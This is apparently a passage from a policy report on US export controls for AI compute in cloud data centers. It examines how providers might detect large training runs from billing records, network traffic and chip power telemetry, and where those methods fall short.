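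BIS anticipated some attempts to split up the computing. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies both within a single data center and across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading one customer's chips across connected sites. But a customer who rents 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators seems to stay below the threshold at all of them, which is the problem Feldgoise and Dohmen described. How the rule treats several Chinese customers at one site is also unclear. BIS refers to computing provided to "an entity", which suggests counting each customer separately, while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" and advises operators to consider separating the capacity that serves those companies from the rest.

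A larger gap is in the United States itself. The license requirement applies to exports and to transfers within or between foreign countries, and BIS describes its target as overseas data centers. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia therefore appears to be outside the rule, although the 2024 proposal would have covered it. For Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the new duties apply mainly to their data centers abroad. BIS has also introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The three companies can presumably still equip their own data centers there, as long as they do not rent too much capacity to a company from a listed country.

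In one case, an operator still has to know what the customer is computing. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same security threat. A Chinese retailer can rent thousands of chips without a license if it uses them to recommend products, but not if it uses them to train a chatbot. Customers have a reason to disclose their workload to get the exemption, which they did not have under the 2024 proposal. But a customer training a language model also has a reason to claim it is running a recommender system, so the operator would need some way to tell the two apart.

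## What billing records and hardware measurements can reveal

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six commercial cloud providers and read the privacy policies of several. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, published while the comment period was still open, they argued that providers already hold much of what they need to spot a large training run. Billing records show which machines a customer rented and for how long, and the customer can hardly falsify them. Providers also monitor power consumption and network traffic across their clusters to keep the equipment working, and some measure how busy each chip is. By design, they generally do not inspect customers' code or data. Power consumption and network traffic go beyond what SIIA had said a provider normally sees, which was only the capacity and type of infrastructure.

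### What a rental record proves

Suppose a customer rents 25,000 AI chips in one cluster, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Training runs lose much of a cluster's speed while chips wait for data and for each other, so assume that the customer gets 40 percent of the maximum. The time needed for 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, is then:

10^26 ÷ (25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

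The provider can use this calculation to rule out some training runs without looking at the customer's programs. If the customer returned the chips after two weeks, the customer could have done at most 3 × 10^25 operations on them, even at full speed, and so did not train a model above the threshold on that cluster alone.

The total is less useful for confirming a large training run than for ruling one out. After 116 days, the provider knows only that a run of 10^26 operations was possible. The customer may instead have trained several smaller models or run inference, which uses the same chips and costs the same per hour. Heim and colleagues therefore treat the total as an upper bound on any single workload.

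Even the upper bound is somewhat loose. At full speed the same cluster would need only 46 days, and the bill does not show how efficiently the customer used it. It also does not show whether the customer used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and many AI chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit ones.

Heim and colleagues thought the size of an order was itself a clue. In 2024, a customer who wanted tens of thousands of chips on a fast network was much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run. Order size is probably a weaker clue now, because companies also need very large clusters to serve their models to users.

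*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing records as ready for use today but limited, because they cover one provider at a time and miss chips that developers own. A provider could use billing records alone to comply with a rule based on capacity, like the one BIS issued in November 2026, but a rule about training also requires it to find out what the chips were doing.

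### Finding the chips that work together

Some Microsoft researchers have described the cloud much as the trade associations did. Huang, Parayil and colleagues (2024), in *Workload Intelligence*, called customers' workloads "essentially opaque to the cloud platform", which typically learns little more than the type of virtual machine. They were writing about ordinary workloads, such as web search and office software, and wanted customers to tell the platform more so that it could run more cheaply. They also noted that platforms already infer some workload characteristics, with "questionable accuracy".

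A provider can observe more about a large training run than about an office program. The training run's chips have to exchange results constantly, and when they are in different machines, this traffic passes through the provider's switches. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider still controls the network even when a customer rents whole machines and runs all the software on them.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used this traffic to diagnose slow training jobs at Huawei Cloud. Engineers there knew which machines each customer had rented, but not how many jobs the customer was running or which machines each job used. The system takes records of how much data moved, when, and between which addresses, but not the data itself. It groups chips that communicate with each other, on the assumption that chips in different jobs do not. One minute of records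 was enough to identify the jobs with 100 percent accuracy. The system could also work out from pauses in the traffic when each training step ended, with a timing error of at most 0.3 percent.

In the example above, a provider with such records could tell a single job on 25,000 chips from ten jobs on 2,500 chips each, which it could not do from the bill alone. The system has been in daily use since October 2024 on a platform that serves hundreds of internal users and partner organizations, and this is the most realistic test of any method discussed here. But the platform exists for training, so the system never had to tell training from inference.

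### Telling training from inference

Inference passes data forward through the model once. Training also works backward through the model to determine how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it.

In 2024, there was little evidence that a provider could use such differences. Heim and colleagues cited a classifier, a program that sorts workloads into categories, that was 95 percent accurate at distinguishing AI workloads with ten different model designs, but that is a different task from separating training from inference. They also warned that researchers in this field had mostly run the workloads themselves, with more uniform software than real customers use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*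 (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) listed workload classification as an unsolved problem.

Three experiments from 2026 directly tested whether hardware measurements can reveal AI training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari) used readings from Nvidia chips' built-in monitoring, including power draw, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp) used a current sensor clamped around a chip's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham) simulated the power consumption of a whole data center.

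| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,404 labeled runs on nine Nvidia chip models, with at most eight chips per machine | 1,610 five-second traces from one Nvidia H200: 930 ordinary, 680 disguised | Simulated five-minute traces, 200 with a large training run and 200 without at each setting |
| Result | 98.2% accuracy; false alarms on 3.06% of samples without training | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work in the ordinary traces | At least 96% of undisguised training runs detected, at a 1% false-alarm rate |
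| Access needed | Genuine readings from every monitored chip | Physical access to the chip's power cables | A meter on the power supply that takes at least two readings a second |
| Tested on customers of a commercial multi-tenant cloud | No, though the researchers rented most of their chips in the cloud | No | No, and not on a real data center either |

The built-in readings are the most practical of the three for a cloud provider because they need no new equipment. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of them every second while running 867 training jobs, 352 inference jobs and 185 other jobs, such as scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier classified 30 seconds of readings at a time. When they trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate, presumably because it had already seen many of the same workloads on other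 chips.

The experiments were far smaller than a frontier training run. Together they used about 117 chip-hours, which the cluster in the example above would use in 17 seconds. In these tests, training on several chips was easier to recognize than training on one, which is encouraging for larger clusters, but eight chips is a small number to extrapolate from.

It is also unclear how many providers could take these readings from their customers' machines. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer does not control the operating system or the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among customers. But on a bare-metal machine the customer runs all the software, so the provider might have to ask the customer to install a monitoring program. On shared machines, virtualization hides low-level readings and prevents a provider from attributing computing to particular users,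 according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026).

Gargiulo and Kulp designed their sensor for an inspector who does not trust the machine's operator. It avoids the software altogether, because an operator could forge the chip's own readings. They found training especially recognizable by the brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights. The sensor took ten million measurements a second, but accuracy barely fell when they kept only one in 256, so cheaper equipment might be enough. However, each trace lasted only five seconds, and they set up the workloads so that every training trace included a complete update. An inspector would have to record for longer if a customer's updates were further apart. The models were also fairly small, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and nobody knows yet whether the results hold for other chips.

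Metering a whole building's power requires the least access and gives the least detail. Kimpson and colleagues relied on a rhythm in large training runs. About once a second, thousands of chips stop computing and exchange results, and their power consumption falls and rises together. The detector tracks this rhythm as its speed changes. The researchers based the training part of their simulation on published measurements of data centers and chips. They had to devise the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real data, so the false-alarm rate is the less certain of their two figures.

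The detector also responds to the rhythm whatever its cause. Kimpson and colleagues mention that large batches of inference or the chips' own power management could produce a similar rhythm. In a hyperscaler's data center, the meter would measure the combined consumption of every customer and the company's own AI projects. Even if an alarm was correct, the provider might not be able to tell from it which customer was training, or whether the training was its own.

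Deliberate concealment lowers detection in all three studies, to less than half in the hardest cases. Before these studies appeared, Ansari considered workload classification ready for use only where customers cooperate, and that still seems right.

Some training also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of the training run producing answers, which is inference, and developers then update its weights based on how good those answers are. If a provider sees mostly inference on a cluster, the customer could be training a model or running one that is already trained.

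### Permission, false alarms and split runs

Heim and colleagues expected that providers could take most of these measurements without changing their existing policies much, as long as the terms of service said clearly what they collected and why. They cited research from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba as evidence that cloud companies already analyze technical data about workloads for business purposes. But they noted that privacy laws can forbid a company to reuse personal data for a new purpose, and permission to measure would not settle whether the Stored Communications Act lets a provider give the results to the government.

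Customers would have reason to ask how detailed the measurements are. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving because they do not include a model's weights, its training data or the customer's code. That description is fair for readings of nine numbers a second, but finer physical measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used such measurements to reconstruct the structure and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. A bank or an AI developer might accept the less detailed monitoring but reject the more detailed kind.

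False alarms would make it impractical to screen every customer. If a provider applied Rahman and Tajdari's classifier once to each of a million customers who were not training anything, a 3.06 percent error rate would produce about 30,600 false alarms. Heim and colleagues thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator.

Billing records solve most of this problem, because only a few customers rent enough chips to matter. If there are 200 of them and none is training, the same error rate produces about six false alarms, few enough for the provider to call each customer. Heim and colleagues proposed roughly this procedure, in which the provider identifies the customers with enough capacity, verifies who they are, asks what they intend to run, checks the answers against its measurements and follows up the doubtful cases. This would also improve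 on the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's idea of relying on customers' certificates, because the provider would have some way to notice a false one.

Combining repeated measurements can also reduce false alarms. A 1 percent false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day at every building. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence over a whole day, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days in which no large training run took place. Real errors may not average out as well, because a customer's unusual but innocent workload could look suspicious every time.

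Better measurements at one company do not solve the problem of split runs, which Feldgoise and Dohmen had raised. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), newer training methods that need less communication between sites have made splitting runs much more feasible, and providers would struggle to detect it without sharing information. Sharing customer information raises other problems, including antitrust issues.

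Heim and colleagues were more optimistic because few providers can supply so much computing. They argued that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much as the last, so if the threshold is just above what the largest existing models used, a developer would have to split a next-generation run among more than ten providers to stay below it at each. This is true for a run of 10^27 operations and a threshold of 10^26, but a run only slightly above the threshold could be split between two providers.

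None of these signals reveals what a model is for. A model trained to find software weaknesses for criminals to exploit could produce the same bill and power consumption as one trained to find them for engineers to fix. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider cannot check which data a customer trained on, or which safety tests it ran, without seeing the customer's code or data. They hoped customers might eventually use protected areas in newer chips to prove such facts without revealing anything else, but nobody had fully validated this in production when they wrote. Even that proof would establish what went into the model, whereas BIS's 2024 definition depended on what someone could later do with it.
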